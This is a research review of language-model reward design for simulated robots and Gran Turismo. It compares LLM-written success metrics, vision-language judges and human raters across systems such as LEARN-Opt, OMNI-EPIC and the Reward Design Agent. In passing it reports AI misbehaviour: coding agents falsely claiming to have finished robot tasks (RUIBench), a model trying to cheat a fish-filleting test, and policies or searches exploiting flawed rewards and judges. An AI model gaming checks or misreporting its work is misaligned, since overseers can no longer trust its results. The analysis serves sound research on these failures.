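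*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares two new search methods that differ only in how they rank candidate rewards. One uses the benchmark's score, while the other uses ratings from a judge model that looks at images of the behaviour and never receives the score. On 21 tasks, the method with access to the score came first and the one without it came second, ahead of all six published methods. The second method's result can't come from choosing rewards by the benchmark's score. The researchers did use that score to develop the method, but only on a few tasks, and the ranking held when those tasks were excluded. The first method's extra lead may mean that the benchmark's score is a better guide than the judge model, or that the search exploited what the score fails to measure.

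Two of the researchers also watched videos of the policies and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark's score on Meta-World (correlation 0.78), but much less on Assistax, where robots help patients (0.36), and on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid (0.26). Low agreement doesn't prove the score is wrong, because a video doesn't show the force on a patient's arm and can make speed hard to judge.

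The ratings of how natural the movement looked are more informative for the humanoid. Of 67 trained policies, nine reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then hand-wrote two simple programs, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the benchmark rewards such behaviour whatever reward the policy was trained on. Few people would call rocking in place walking, but finer distinctions would mean little because there were only two raters, both of whom were also authors.

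Assistax also provides a real second metric, a separate reward for what patients would prefer. One policy for scratching an itch did well on the benchmark's main reward but poorly on this one. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of a 300-kilogram object. One policy doesn't show how often a search produces such behaviour, but the main reward would not have exposed the problem however many times the policy was retrained.

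## Can a language model write the success metric?

A language model that can write reward functions can also write code that measures success, and several systems already rely on such code. The code usually runs, and on tasks where success depends on one or two simulator variables, it mostly agrees with metrics that people wrote. Checking whether the code measures what the user meant is harder, especially when the same model wrote both the metric and the reward from the same task description.

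### How LEARN-Opt builds a metric

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, present LEARN-Opt, a reward search modeled on Eureka that doesn't need the user to provide the success metric F. The user provides the task objective, such as "Open the cabinet door", and a text description of the system, which lists what the robot observes, what it can do, and how episodes start and end. LEARN-Opt does not take the simulator's code as input.

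1. The language model turns the system description into a list of named states and actions, then writes eight candidate rewards.
2. The simulator trains a policy on each candidate. It then runs the finished policies and records their observations and actions in tables with named columns.
3. The model reasons step by step about what a good policy would do. It proposes a measurement and explains how to calculate and judge it.
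4. A further prompt has the model turn the proposal into a Python function. LEARN-Opt tries the function on a sample of the recorded data to make sure it works.
5. The model writes a second function, which ranks the candidates by the measurement. The two functions together form an analyzer.
6. LEARN-Opt repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has three analyzers. Each votes for one candidate, and the majority decides.

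The model receives the winning reward and its measurements, then writes eight variations on that reward. The analyzers stay the same for the rest of the search, so a poor metric from the first round affects every later choice.

An analyzer can use only what the tables contain, whereas Eureka's F can use any variable in the simulator. In the Isaac Lab version, the metric for the ant and the humanoid uses a variable that the robot doesn't observe. For the kettle task, LEARN-Opt could count the balls in the bucket only if the recorded data included their positions.

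### Results on five tasks

Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten complete searches per task with LEARN-Opt and ten with the Isaac Lab version of Eureka, using 40 candidates per search in their main settings. The language model was gpt-4.1-nano, which is small and cheap. They wrote a metric for each task by hand to score the final rewards, and Eureka also used these metrics during its searches. The table shows the scores of new policies trained with four random seeds that the searches had not used.

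| Task and hand-written metric | Simulator's original reward | Eureka, average of 10 searches | LEARN-Opt, average of 10 | LEARN-Opt, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
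| Cabinet: share of steps with the door open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average search with either system produced a worse reward than the original on every task. LEARN-Opt's best reward beat the original on four tasks and Eureka's best on three, although many of these differences are within the uncertainty. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run several searches and keep the best result.

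But they used the hand-written metrics to pick the best of the ten rewards. A user who chose LEARN-Opt because no metric existed could not pick the best reward this way, so the average column is a better guide for them than the best-of-ten column.

The clearest test of the generated metrics compares LEARN-Opt with a version that differs only in using hand-written ones. With hand-written metrics, the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter's average error fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The humanoid and cabinet results hardly changed, and the pole result got somewhat worse. With only ten searches per version, the ant's gain is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but not certain. The generated metrics seem to have hurt performance on two tasks and done little or no harm on the other three.

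This comparison also shows that LEARN-Opt's lead over Eureka on the cabinet task didn't come from its generated metrics, since LEARN-Opt averaged 0.15 with them and 0.16 with the hand-written one. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's failure to the simulator code in its prompt, which left a gap between the stated objective and the information about the task.

The LEARN-Opt paper acknowledges that the method did not consistently find a better reward for the humanoid, that repeated searches waste computation, and that its rewards can overfit the random seed used in the search. On the cabinet task, the best score was 0.82 with the search seed but 0.52 with new ones.

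### Agreement with a person's choice

Cardenoso and Caarls also tested the metrics for the ant, the humanoid and the cabinet without running new searches. They took 150 sets of recorded results at random, had the analyzers pick the best candidate in each, and checked whether the hand-written metric ranked the same one first.

Agreement improved with more analyzers, but only up to three. It fell when each analyzer used more than one metric. The extra metrics weren't necessarily bad. The hand-written metric for the ant measures only speed, so an analyzer that also considered stability would count as wrong whenever it preferred a slightly slower ant that was less likely to fall.

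Based on the test, the researchers used three analyzers with one metric each. So although LEARN-Opt can run without a hand-written metric, they chose its settings using hand-written metrics on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

### What the task text leaves open

The objective is only "Open the cabinet door", but the system description defines the door as open when its joint position is greater than 0.35, and later repeats this as the condition for success. The model mainly had to turn this definition into code. Cardenoso and Caarls wrote the descriptions partly from the simulator's source code, so a person had already found the relevant variable and threshold.

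Suppose the description lacked the definition. A model might then write this metric (an invented example, like the one for running below):

score = share of steps with door position > 0.3

The threshold of 0.3 is a guess. People who wrote metrics for this task disagreed on the value, and Ma and colleagues used 0.39. Using the metric also means assuming that it doesn't matter whether the robot pulls the handle or hooks a finger behind the edge of the door.

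When to measure matters just as much. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps. Robot A opens the door at step 100 and pushes it shut at step 150. Robot B opens it at step 300 and leaves it open.

| Possible metric | Robot A | Robot B | Better robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the door ever open? | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Share of steps with the door open | 0.10 | 0.40 | B |
| Was the door open at the end? | 0 | 1 | B |
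| Steps until the door first opened | 100 | 300 | A |

All four metrics are reasonable readings of the sentence, but they don't agree on the winner. The hand-written metric measures the share of steps. According to the system description, the simulator resets the scene when the door position exceeds 0.39. If so, a robot that pulls the door wide open has to start again with a closed door, while one that stops at 0.37 keeps scoring.

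"Run naturally" leaves far more open. For the humanoid, a model could write:

score = average forward speed + average uprightness − average change in joint torque per step − difference between the average speeds of the left and right leg joints

The humanoid's recorded data contain everything needed to compute this formula, so the code would run. But the word "naturally" doesn't specify uprightness, smooth torques or equal leg speeds, so the model's choice of these criteria was a guess. Human sprinters lean forward when they accelerate, which would lower their score. A humanoid that moves in squat jumps, as one of Eureka's did before a person objected, uses both legs in the same way, so it would not be penalized for asymmetry.

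The weights are guesses too. Uprightness can add at most 1, while the humanoids in the table ran at speeds of 4 to 6. A gait that raises the speed by 2 would outweigh any loss of posture between fully upright and horizontal. The formula would therefore rank policies largely by speed, even though its terms look like a definition of natural running.

### How often generated tests are wrong

An earlier system, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), provides a measurement of the error rate. In it, a language model keeps inventing new tasks for a simulated robot. For each task, the model writes a description, the code for the simulated world, a reward function, and a function called get_success, which returns true if the robot has done the task. A learning algorithm then trains a policy on the reward. If get_success returns true, the task joins an archive of solved tasks, which the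 model uses to develop harder ones. If not, the model revises the environment and tries again.

In a study with 50 participants, people's judgments matched the success test's result 72.7% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. In one run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, the robots passed 16 tasks and failed six. If people's judgments and the test results both had that success rate but were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree about 60% of the time. The 72.7% figure also combines false acceptances, which put unsolved tasks in the archive as stepping stones, with false rejections, which waste solved ones.

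*SEES* (2026) reports much better agreement, though in an easier setting. It improves a pretrained robot policy by having it practise the steps it fails most often, such as putting a drumstick in a bowl. GPT-5.6-Sol writes a success test for each step from the instruction, the names of the relevant objects, and documentation for simulator functions, such as one that checks whether the robot is grasping an object.

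To check the generated tests, the researchers ran the policy 50 times on each of 18 kitchen tasks and compared the tests' verdicts with those of the benchmark's own tests. The two sets of tests agreed on the outcome of 95.9% of episodes. All the disagreements were on five tasks, where they averaged about 15% of episodes.

The difference from OMNI-EPIC's 72.7% can't be attributed to two years of progress in language models alone, because OMNI-EPIC's tests judged newly invented tasks and were compared with human judgments, whereas the tests in *SEES* covered short kitchen actions and were compared with other code. The code used for comparison can also be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots, reports that one analysis of failed robot episodes found that about a quarter involved a success condition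 that the instruction didn't mention or that contradicted the instruction.

The kitchen episodes also came from a policy that had not yet trained on the generated tests. The generated test is also the reward, giving 1 when the step is first complete for three consecutive moments and 0 otherwise. A policy may find a loophole only once it earns reward for doing so, so agreement on these episodes doesn't rule out loopholes.

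A better test of the whole method is its performance on multi-step tasks not used in training, where the benchmark's own tests determined success. The success rate rose from 3.5% to 6.1% with one pretrained policy and from 6.0% to 7.1% with another. These gains are small, but they can't have come from exploiting the generated tests.

### One misreading in both programs

A low F score can reveal that a model has misunderstood the task, but only if the model didn't make the same mistake in both R and F. Suppose a model misreads 10% of tasks when writing each program. If its errors in R and F are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of tasks and exactly one will be wrong in 18%. In most of those 18%, the policy will do something other than what F measures, so the score will be low and someone may investigate. If the model instead makes the same mistakes in both programs, both will be wrong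 in 10% of tasks, and a policy that learns the wrong behavior in those tasks will get a high score.

Li and colleagues mention a chair-folding reward, written by a system called RoboGen, that encouraged unfolding the chair. One possible cause is an error about which end of a joint's range means "folded". A success test containing the same error would accept the unfolded chair.

Printed code from OMNI-EPIC appears to contain a real example. The robot has to cross water by jumping between moving platforms, and the task description says that the episode ends if it falls in. The model built the water as a solid box, but its code checks for a fall by testing whether the robot's base is below the water's surface. A robot that dropped onto the box would stay on top of it, so the episode would continue. The robot could then roll across the water and, if it can jump half a metre, hop onto the last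 platform.

The success test would accept this, because it checks only that the robot is less than 1.5 metres horizontally from the centre of the last platform. The reward for progress uses the same horizontal distance. This conclusion comes from the code, not from a recorded attempt, so the behaviour may never have happened in training. Faldor and colleagues keep the success test out of training, but that gives little protection here, because the world, the reward and the success test all depend on one model's mistaken idea of water.

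LEARN-Opt is exposed to the same problem. In the main experiments, a single model wrote the rewards and the metrics from the same two texts, so a mistake in the texts reaches both. For instance, the humanoid's description gives the observation size as 36 numbers, apparently copied from the ant's description, but the list below it adds up to 75. That mistake is probably harmless, but a wrong sign or threshold would not be.

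### Attempts to keep the errors apart

LEARN-Opt's voting should remove errors that differ between analyzers. If each analyzer were wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three would be wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. Errors shared by all the analyzers would remain however many voted. If many of the remaining errors were shared, that would explain why using more than three analyzers brought no clear gain, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

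Different models can also write the reward and the metric. Cardenoso and Caarls tried this with gpt-4.1-nano for the rewards and the larger gpt-4.1-mini for the metrics. It was the only one of seven configurations whose best reward beat the original on the humanoid. The improvement may come from the better model rather than from using two models, and two models from the same developer may well misinterpret a sentence in the same way.

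Even a new copy of the same model can catch some errors. *RUIBench* (2026) studied coding agents that operate robots and found that they often claim to have finished a task after failing it. A new copy of the model behind one agent, Codex, recognised 80.9% of the false claims when shown only the final camera images that the agent had already received. This figure doesn't measure how many true claims it would also reject. The errors also concerned what had happened rather than what the instruction meant, and a new copy would tend to interpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

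Some systems divide the work more strictly. In PyRUA-DataFarm, which Li and colleagues describe, a coding agent rebuilds a real task in simulation and produces demonstrations for a robot to learn from. One role writes the success test, which is frozen before another role writes the program that does the task. A separate reviewer examines every episode. On five real two-handed tasks, policies trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of demonstrations by human operators. The real trials are a good check on the result, but they don't show how much the division of roles contributed.

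Other checks use the behaviour itself. AnyTask, another system in the survey, compares its generated success tests with a vision-language model's judgments of the same attempts. Disagreements can expose a faulty test, but only if the model is reliable. Gym-Anything for Robotics has an adversarial agent try to break each generated simulation with moves the robot could legally make, and the agent found a real defect in about three quarters of 25 simulations. In another case, a model asked to fillet a fish tried to cheat by putting the whole fish in the pan, and the generated test gave it no reward.

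Such an attack can find a flaw in code, but recognising a misreading of the task requires an independent understanding of the task. The simplest source is the user, who can read a ten-line metric, or score a few hand-made attempts with it, before the search starts. Li and colleagues propose measuring the remaining errors by taking a sample of tasks that a system has accepted and scoring them with tests that people wrote and the system never used. They list this as an open problem.

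## Can a model that watches the behaviour replace the metric?

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, could watch what each trained policy does and choose the best one instead of writing code for the success metric, F. Such a judge model would be most useful for tasks that are hard to capture in code, like running naturally. In one racing game, a judge model chose between two drivers almost as reliably as people did. But the search that used it worked well only when a person also commented on the results, and the researchers still had to write a metric to test their final drivers.

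### Racing without a success metric

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Michel Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward search that doesn't use F. (This is not the Ma who led the work on Eureka.) The team, mostly from Sony AI, wanted a driver for the game Gran Turismo 7. They gave the search a deliberately vague instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Code can easily check who won, but human experts usually judge sportsmanship. Their baseline was GT Sophy, Sony's own agent, which outraces top human players. Game designers and reinforcement learning experts had refined its reward over a long period.

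One iteration of the search runs as follows.

1. GPT-4o writes ten candidate rewards. It receives the names and descriptions of the game's variables, but not the game's code.
2. A filter keeps five of them.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each of the five, for a fifth of the usual training time.
4. The judge model, GPT-4.1, compares every pair of policies, which takes ten comparisons.
5. A ranking method turns the ten results into an order, and the top policy wins.
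6. One of the researchers watches the winner and writes comments. GPT-4o receives the comments, the winning reward and its training record, and writes the next ten candidates.

A search trains 20 policies over four iterations, and the researcher watches only four of them. The team then trains new policies on the final reward for the full time. The candidates get less time because full training of GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The judge therefore compares drivers that are still learning, and it may reject a reward whose driver improves slowly at first but ends up best.

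A video of a policy driving four laps lasts 10 to 30 minutes, which is too long for the judge, so the judge receives only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter. This footage is split into 15-second clips at ten frames per second. For each clip, GPT-4.1 gets the images and the game's data for both cars and describes what each car does. A language model then reads all the descriptions and picks the better driver, without the option of a tie.

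### From comparisons to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, converts pairwise results into a score for each policy. It gives each policy i a positive strength wᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

The method then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose a judge compares three policies 15 times per pair, with these results:

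| Pair | Wins | Share won by the first | Share predicted by strengths A = 4, B = 2, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10 to 5 | 67% | 4/6 = 67% |
| B against C | 10 to 5 | 67% | 2/3 = 67% |
| A against C | 12 to 3 | 80% | 4/5 = 80% |

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, so A ranks first. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. The model can also fill in missing comparisons. If A and C had never been compared, the odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C would still imply odds of 4 to 1 for A over C.

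In the Gran Turismo search, the judge compares each pair exactly once, so the model gives the same order as counting wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win and the model can't rank one above another.

A policy's strength also depends on the policies it is compared with, so a bad driver can come first among five bad drivers. The judge compares only policies from the same iteration, so the search cannot tell whether an earlier winner drove better than a later one. According to the pseudo-code, it returns the winner of the last iteration. Eureka can return its best reward from any iteration because F scores are comparable across iterations.

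### Reusing old comparisons to screen new rewards

The filter in step 2 saves training time by testing new rewards on the judge's earlier choices. It calculates the average reward per step that a new reward function would have given to each of two earlier drivers. The function agrees with the judge if it gives more to the driver the judge preferred. With n stored comparisons, of which the function agrees with P, its score is

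σ = (2P − n) / n

A function that agrees with 8 of 10 comparisons scores 0.6. Full agreement gives 1, full disagreement −1, and random rewards about 0. The five functions with the highest scores go on to training.

Michel Ma and colleagues pooled 400 comparisons from ten searches to test whether σ predicts which of two rewards will train the policy that the judge prefers. Its predictions were clearly better than chance only with about 100 stored comparisons. A single search has none in its first iteration and only 30 by its fourth, so they conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results. The test also drew the comparisons to be predicted from the same pool as the stored ones. Unless the team removed the overlap, the test somewhat overstates the filter's accuracy.

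### A hand-written metric for the final test

To compare their drivers with GT Sophy, the researchers needed a measure of success after all. Each driver starts last in a four-lap race against 19 cars controlled by the game, and gets this score:

- its finishing place, if its time in contact with other cars and its time off the course are both within set limits;
- last place, if either time is over its limit.

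The team ran 100 races per driver and kept the middle half by performance. To set the limits, they trained five GT Sophy agents and took the highest contact time and off-course time among them. All five therefore pass, which the team acknowledges favours GT Sophy.

This metric has the same kinds of gaps as the metrics for robot tasks. Earlier racing research used collision time to measure sportsmanship, but some of the new agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts, so the team added off-course time. Contact time also counts equally against a driver who rams another car and one who gets rammed, whereas GT Sophy's reward has a complicated term meant to identify who was at fault. A driver who forces another car off the track without touching it isn't penalized.

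But the search never used this metric to choose rewards, so a good score on it is better evidence than a good F score in Eureka.

### Results with and without a person's comments

Michel Ma and colleagues ran ten searches with each of three versions. One follows Text2Reward, an earlier system that writes a single reward per iteration and revises it after human comments. In another, a language model writes the comments instead of a person.

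| Version | Policies trained per iteration | Comments from | Searches whose driver stayed within both limits | Searches whose driver beat GT Sophy's average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | a researcher | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Text2Reward variant | 1 | a researcher | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human comments | 5 | a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The full system's best driver averaged 243 metres from the leading car, compared with 318 for GT Sophy and 549 for a human expert who regularly ranks in the top 5% of players. The 243-metre result comes from the best of ten searches, so a typical search would do worse.

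Comparing the full system with the Text2Reward variant helps show what the judge adds. A judge that chose among five policies at random would do no better than training one policy per iteration. The full system did better on both measures, but with ten searches per version, gaps this large would arise by chance about half the time. Its reported average finishing places were also better, so the judge probably helped, but the evidence is weak.

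The evidence that the person's comments helped is much stronger. A drop from 10 valid drivers to 3 would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The same judge chose the winners in both versions, so its choices alone weren't enough to produce clean drivers.

The comparison may still exaggerate what only a person can contribute. The prompt for the automatic comments limited the language model to describing the driving, without judging whether it was good or bad. A researcher could write that the car bumps into others too often, while the model could only report the bumps. A model allowed to criticise might have done better.

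A person's comments may matter so much because the instruction doesn't specify how to trade one goal against another. In the full system, all 200 trained rewards had terms for collisions, track limits and forward progress, and differed mainly in their weights. When the researchers adjusted the weights, nearly all the rewards correlated almost perfectly with one whose policy had beaten GT Sophy. They then retrained policies on two of the weak rewards with adjusted weights. One policy improved, while the other finished higher but collided more. A researcher who watches a race can say whether the policy accepts too much or too little contact to gain a place, which is a judgement about sportsmanship.

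The team also tried racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible, two tasks that nobody had attempted with reinforcement learning in this game. People who watched the results judged that one search was enough for each. A judge model would be most useful for tasks like these, which have no metric, but without a metric nobody knows how close the drivers came to the best possible performance.

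### How often the judge agrees with people

Michel Ma and colleagues tested the judge directly, using the five policies from each of ten randomly chosen iterations. Pairing the policies within each iteration gave 100 pairs. Ten people who knew the game each watched videos of 20 to 30 pairs and chose the better driver in each. At least two people evaluated each pair.

| Who chose | Agreement with people |
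|---|---|
| Another person | 78.54% |
| Judge with images and game data | 74.14% |
| Judge with game data only | 71.48% |
| Judge with images only | 62.96% |

Random choices would agree 50% of the time. With about 100 pairs, the four-point gap between the full judge and a person could easily be due to chance.

A very good judge could agree with people more often than people agree with each other, although the paper treats the agreement between people as an upper bound. If each pair has a right answer and everyone makes mistakes independently, two people who are each right 88% of the time agree on about 79% of pairs, because they are either both right or both wrong. A perfect judge would agree with them 88% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the full judge's agreement rate implies that it is right about 82% of the time, and the image-only rate implies about 67%.

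The judge seems to get more of its information from numbers than from images. Removing the images lowered its score by less than three points, while removing the game data lowered it by eleven. People did better with only the videos. This matters little in a simulator, where exact speeds and positions are always available. For a real robot with only a camera, the image-only figure is more relevant. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be better at interpreting video.

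### Judges that criticise instead of ranking

A judge model can also explain what is wrong with a policy, which helps the model that writes the rewards revise them. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge only for this purpose. In its system, RE-GoT, GPT-4o first draws up a graph of the task, in which the points are stages such as "button unpressed" and the links between them are the robot's actions. It then writes rewards for the steps that the robot has to learn. After training, Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the reward code, summary statistics for each reward term and a video of the policy. It describes the video, lists problems with the motion and suggests changes to the reward.

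On ten household tasks, RE-GoT's rewards led to an average success rate of 74.5%, compared with 42.25% for RoboGen's original rewards, which a language model wrote. For turning on a lamp, success rose from 57.5% after two rounds of revision to 80% after eight. But Yao and colleagues report no results without the judge, so the gain could come from the graph or from repeated revision instead. In one drawer-opening task, success declined late in training, and they suspect the judge misread the videos.

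The Reward Design Agent, by Lee and colleagues, combines criticism with ranking. GPT-5 first breaks the instruction into subtasks. For a humanoid that must push a box to a target, one subtask is to place both hands on the back of the box. After training, GPT-5 receives images from three attempts per policy, along with the reward code and the value of every reward term over time. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains each score. The average score ranks the candidates, and the explanations guide the next revision.

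In the package task, one policy pushed the box with its torso. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and reworded it to require continuous contact with both hands. It then changed the reward so that moving the box earned little without this contact. The success rate was already 100% early in the search, because the benchmark's test checks only whether the box is within 10 centimetres of the target. The score for following the instruction was 0.30 at that point and rose to 0.68 in later iterations, an improvement that the success rate could not have guided because it was already at its maximum.

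The Reward Design Agent still uses the coded success test. Its prompts for writing subtasks and rewards include the test, along with an instruction to add a large bonus when an attempt passes. That bonus then appears in the data the judge receives. In one example, a robot arm has to plug in a charger, and success requires it to be within 5 millimetres of the right position. The judge, GPT-5, gave the insertion a score of 0 and cited the success bonus, which had stayed at zero. Without this number, it would have had to recognise a gap of a few millimetres in an image.

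CARD, by Sun and colleagues, uses ordinary code instead of a judge model to check revised rewards against stored successes and failures. If a reward gets fewer than 80% of the comparisons right, CARD skips training and sends the language model the percentage and the details of two attempts.

In a door-unlocking task, the language model responded to such feedback by removing a term for rotating the lock and adding a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal. The robot's success rate then rose considerably. A success bonus makes CARD's check easy to pass because only successful attempts receive it. But a bonus alone gives no guidance to a robot that has never succeeded, so passing the check doesn't show that a robot can learn from the reward. Passing the Gran Turismo filter doesn't show this either.

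| System | What the evaluator receives | What it returns | Coded success test in the search? | What scores the final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo search, Michel Ma and colleagues | images and game data for two policies | the better policy | no, but a person comments on each winner | finishing place, with limits on contact and off-course time |
| RE-GoT, Yao and colleagues | video, reward code, reward statistics | written criticism | yes, written by the language model | success rate |
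| Reward Design Agent, Lee and colleagues | images, reward code, reward values | subtask scores with explanations | yes, in the prompts and the success bonus | benchmark's success test, and ratings by another model |
| CARD, Sun and colleagues | rewards and success labels of stored attempts | share of comparisons in the right order | yes, to label the attempts | success rate |

### People as judges

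People can also do the ranking. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) recruited ten evaluators for each generation of 16 rewards. Each evaluator watched 20 pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, chose the better clip or declared a tie, and ticked boxes for what was good or needed work. Elo ratings, which use much the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, turned the choices into scores. Seven generations require 1,400 comparisons, or about 27 hours of watching. A new group of evaluators then compared the final policies. For a running humanoid, the search guided by people reached a rating of 1586, against 1514 for the same search guided by a hand-written metric, so people would prefer the first about 60% of the time. This is a modest gain for the labour involved, and it comes from only two runs of each search. Hazra and colleagues used human evaluators because they consider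 a good metric about as hard to write as a good reward, but they also scored the results with hand-written metrics.

### What a judge model misses

The Gran Turismo judge sees at most three minutes of a race that lasts at least ten. A driver that starts cleanly and rams other cars on the last lap would look fine to it, although the final metric would catch the contact.

The judge can also miss small offences within those three minutes. The limits apply to total contact time and total off-course time, which code can add up exactly. The judge instead turns each 15-second clip into a written description, and a language model compares the descriptions. The descriptions may leave out a tenth of a second of contact in each clip. This might help explain why the searches without human comments failed, since their drivers mostly went over these limits.

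A judge that works from images also misses anything the images don't show, such as the force that one simulated care robot put on a patient's arm. Designers can add such measurements to the judge's input, but then they have to know in advance which ones matter, as they would when writing a metric.

### Do the selected policies exploit the judge?

The policy never receives the judge's verdict during training, just as it never receives F in Eureka, so the judge's errors matter only when the search chooses among candidates or revises a reward. If the judge consistently overrates some kind of behaviour, the search will tend to pick rewards that produce it.

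The results of Lee and colleagues probably include an example. They evaluated final policies with the benchmark's success test and with GPT-4.1, which watched videos and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour followed the instruction. They rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

| Four humanoid tasks | Rating, Reward Design Agent | Rating, Eureka | Success rate, Reward Design Agent | Success rate, Eureka |
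|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver a package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Open a door and go through | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

In the basketball task, the humanoid has to catch a ball and throw it into the basket. The Reward Design Agent's policies got the top rating but never passed the success test. Its designers also report that rewards for catching kept the robot from exploring throws at the basket. The top rating on the scale means that the robot achieved every goal, so the rating is almost certainly wrong.

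The error affects the main comparison. If the basketball rating were 0 instead of 1, the Reward Design Agent would average 0.45, slightly below Eureka. Without the basketball task, the agent averages 0.60 and Eureka 0.46, so the agent's advantage in following instructions doesn't depend entirely on that task. But this comparison covers only three tasks, with three training runs each.

It is harder to tell whether the search exploited the judge. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to choose the rewards and GPT-4.1 to rate the results. But both models come from OpenAI and may overrate the same behaviour. If they do, a search guided by GPT-5 will have an advantage in GPT-4.1's ratings over Eureka, whose search doesn't use a judge. The basketball result fits this explanation, since the policy with the higher rating had the lower success rate, but it could also be a simple rating error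 unrelated to the search.

Other results suggest that judges do more good than harm, at least in short searches. When Lee and colleagues added visual analysis to a version of Eureka, success on the charger and package tasks rose from 0.55 to 0.83. The benchmark's code measured success, so the gain can't be due to a lenient judge. The judge-guided search in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also did well on a benchmark score that its judge never received. But these searches are small. The Gran Turismo judge chooses among five policies at a time, and the Reward Design Agent's among four or eight. A search through hundreds of candidates, like Eureka's, would have many more chances to find a policy that the judge overrates.

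## Does a success metric only move the specification problem?

A reward search can't start until somebody has specified what counts as success. The user may write a success metric F, describe success to a language model, or choose between videos. If this is as hard as writing a reward function, the search saves the user very little work.

Hazra and colleagues, who built REvolve, make the strongest form of this objection. They call Eureka's need for a metric a "chicken-and-egg dilemma", since anyone able to design a good one "could arguably design an effective reward function just as easily". Michel Ma and colleagues, who ran the Gran Turismo search, claim only that designing a metric is "not necessarily simpler" than designing a reward. Cardenoso and Caarls say that Eureka's users have to put their effort into the metric rather than the reward, and that this can also be difficult.

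The strongest form of the objection is a dilemma. If F omits something the user cares about, such as a natural gait, nothing in the search favors it. To write an F that omits nothing, the user has to turn the whole goal into code, which was supposed to be the hard part.

The second half of this argument assumes that rewards are hard to write only because goals are hard to state. Experiments by Singh, Sorg and their colleagues showed that rewards are also hard to write because a limited agent often learns better from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues add that designers are limited too and may write down something other than what they want. A reward search addresses the agent's limits by looking for a reward R that trains policies to score well on F, but it doesn't correct the designer's mistakes in F.

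### What a reward must do that a metric need not

A reward has to guide a policy that is still bad at the task, so it needs to give a useful signal at every step. The metric that Hazra and colleagues wrote by hand for a running humanoid is its average forward speed if it stays up for all 1,000 steps, and 0 if it falls. That is a sensible test of a trained humanoid, but an untrained one falls long before step 1,000, so every early attempt would score 0 and give the policy no useful signal. The expert-written reward they used for comparison gives 15 points for each step the humanoid stays up, plus about 3.1 points for each metre per second of forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A humanoid that falls at step 40 therefore earns more than one that falls at step 30.

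The terms of a reward also need balanced weights. In this example, staying up earns as much reward as running at 4.8 metres per second. With a much larger bonus for staying up, standing still would earn almost as much as running, and with a much smaller one the humanoid might do best by lunging forward and falling. The metric avoids this problem by scoring any fall as 0.

Hazra and colleagues also show how much a reward's weights can matter. For a simulated car, they trained policies on a reward with four terms (position on the road, speed, distance from obstacles and smooth steering), using 17 different sets of weights. The policies' F scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, with 0.60 for equal weights. Some of that spread is probably due to chance in training. But even after choosing the reward's terms, the researchers needed F to choose the weights, so they still needed a metric even though they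 could write a reward.

A success metric is also calculated far less often than a reward. REvolve trains 16 policies in each of seven generations, and each humanoid policy trains for 5 million steps. That makes 560 million reward calculations, but only 112 policies to score. Scoring can therefore be slow, and can involve a long test, a large judge model or a person, none of which would be practical 560 million times.

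Finally, a reward has to withstand direct optimisation, because training adjusts the policy towards whatever earns more reward. A search optimises F only by choosing among a few hundred trained policies, so it is less likely to find rare flaws in F. Suppose one candidate reward in 10,000 would train a policy that exploits a particular flaw. If the candidates are independent, a search of 400 has only a 4% chance of finding that flaw. If one candidate in 50 would produce the exploit, the search is almost certain to find it.

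People who already have a metric still struggle to write rewards, as about half of the participants did in the study by Booth and colleagues.

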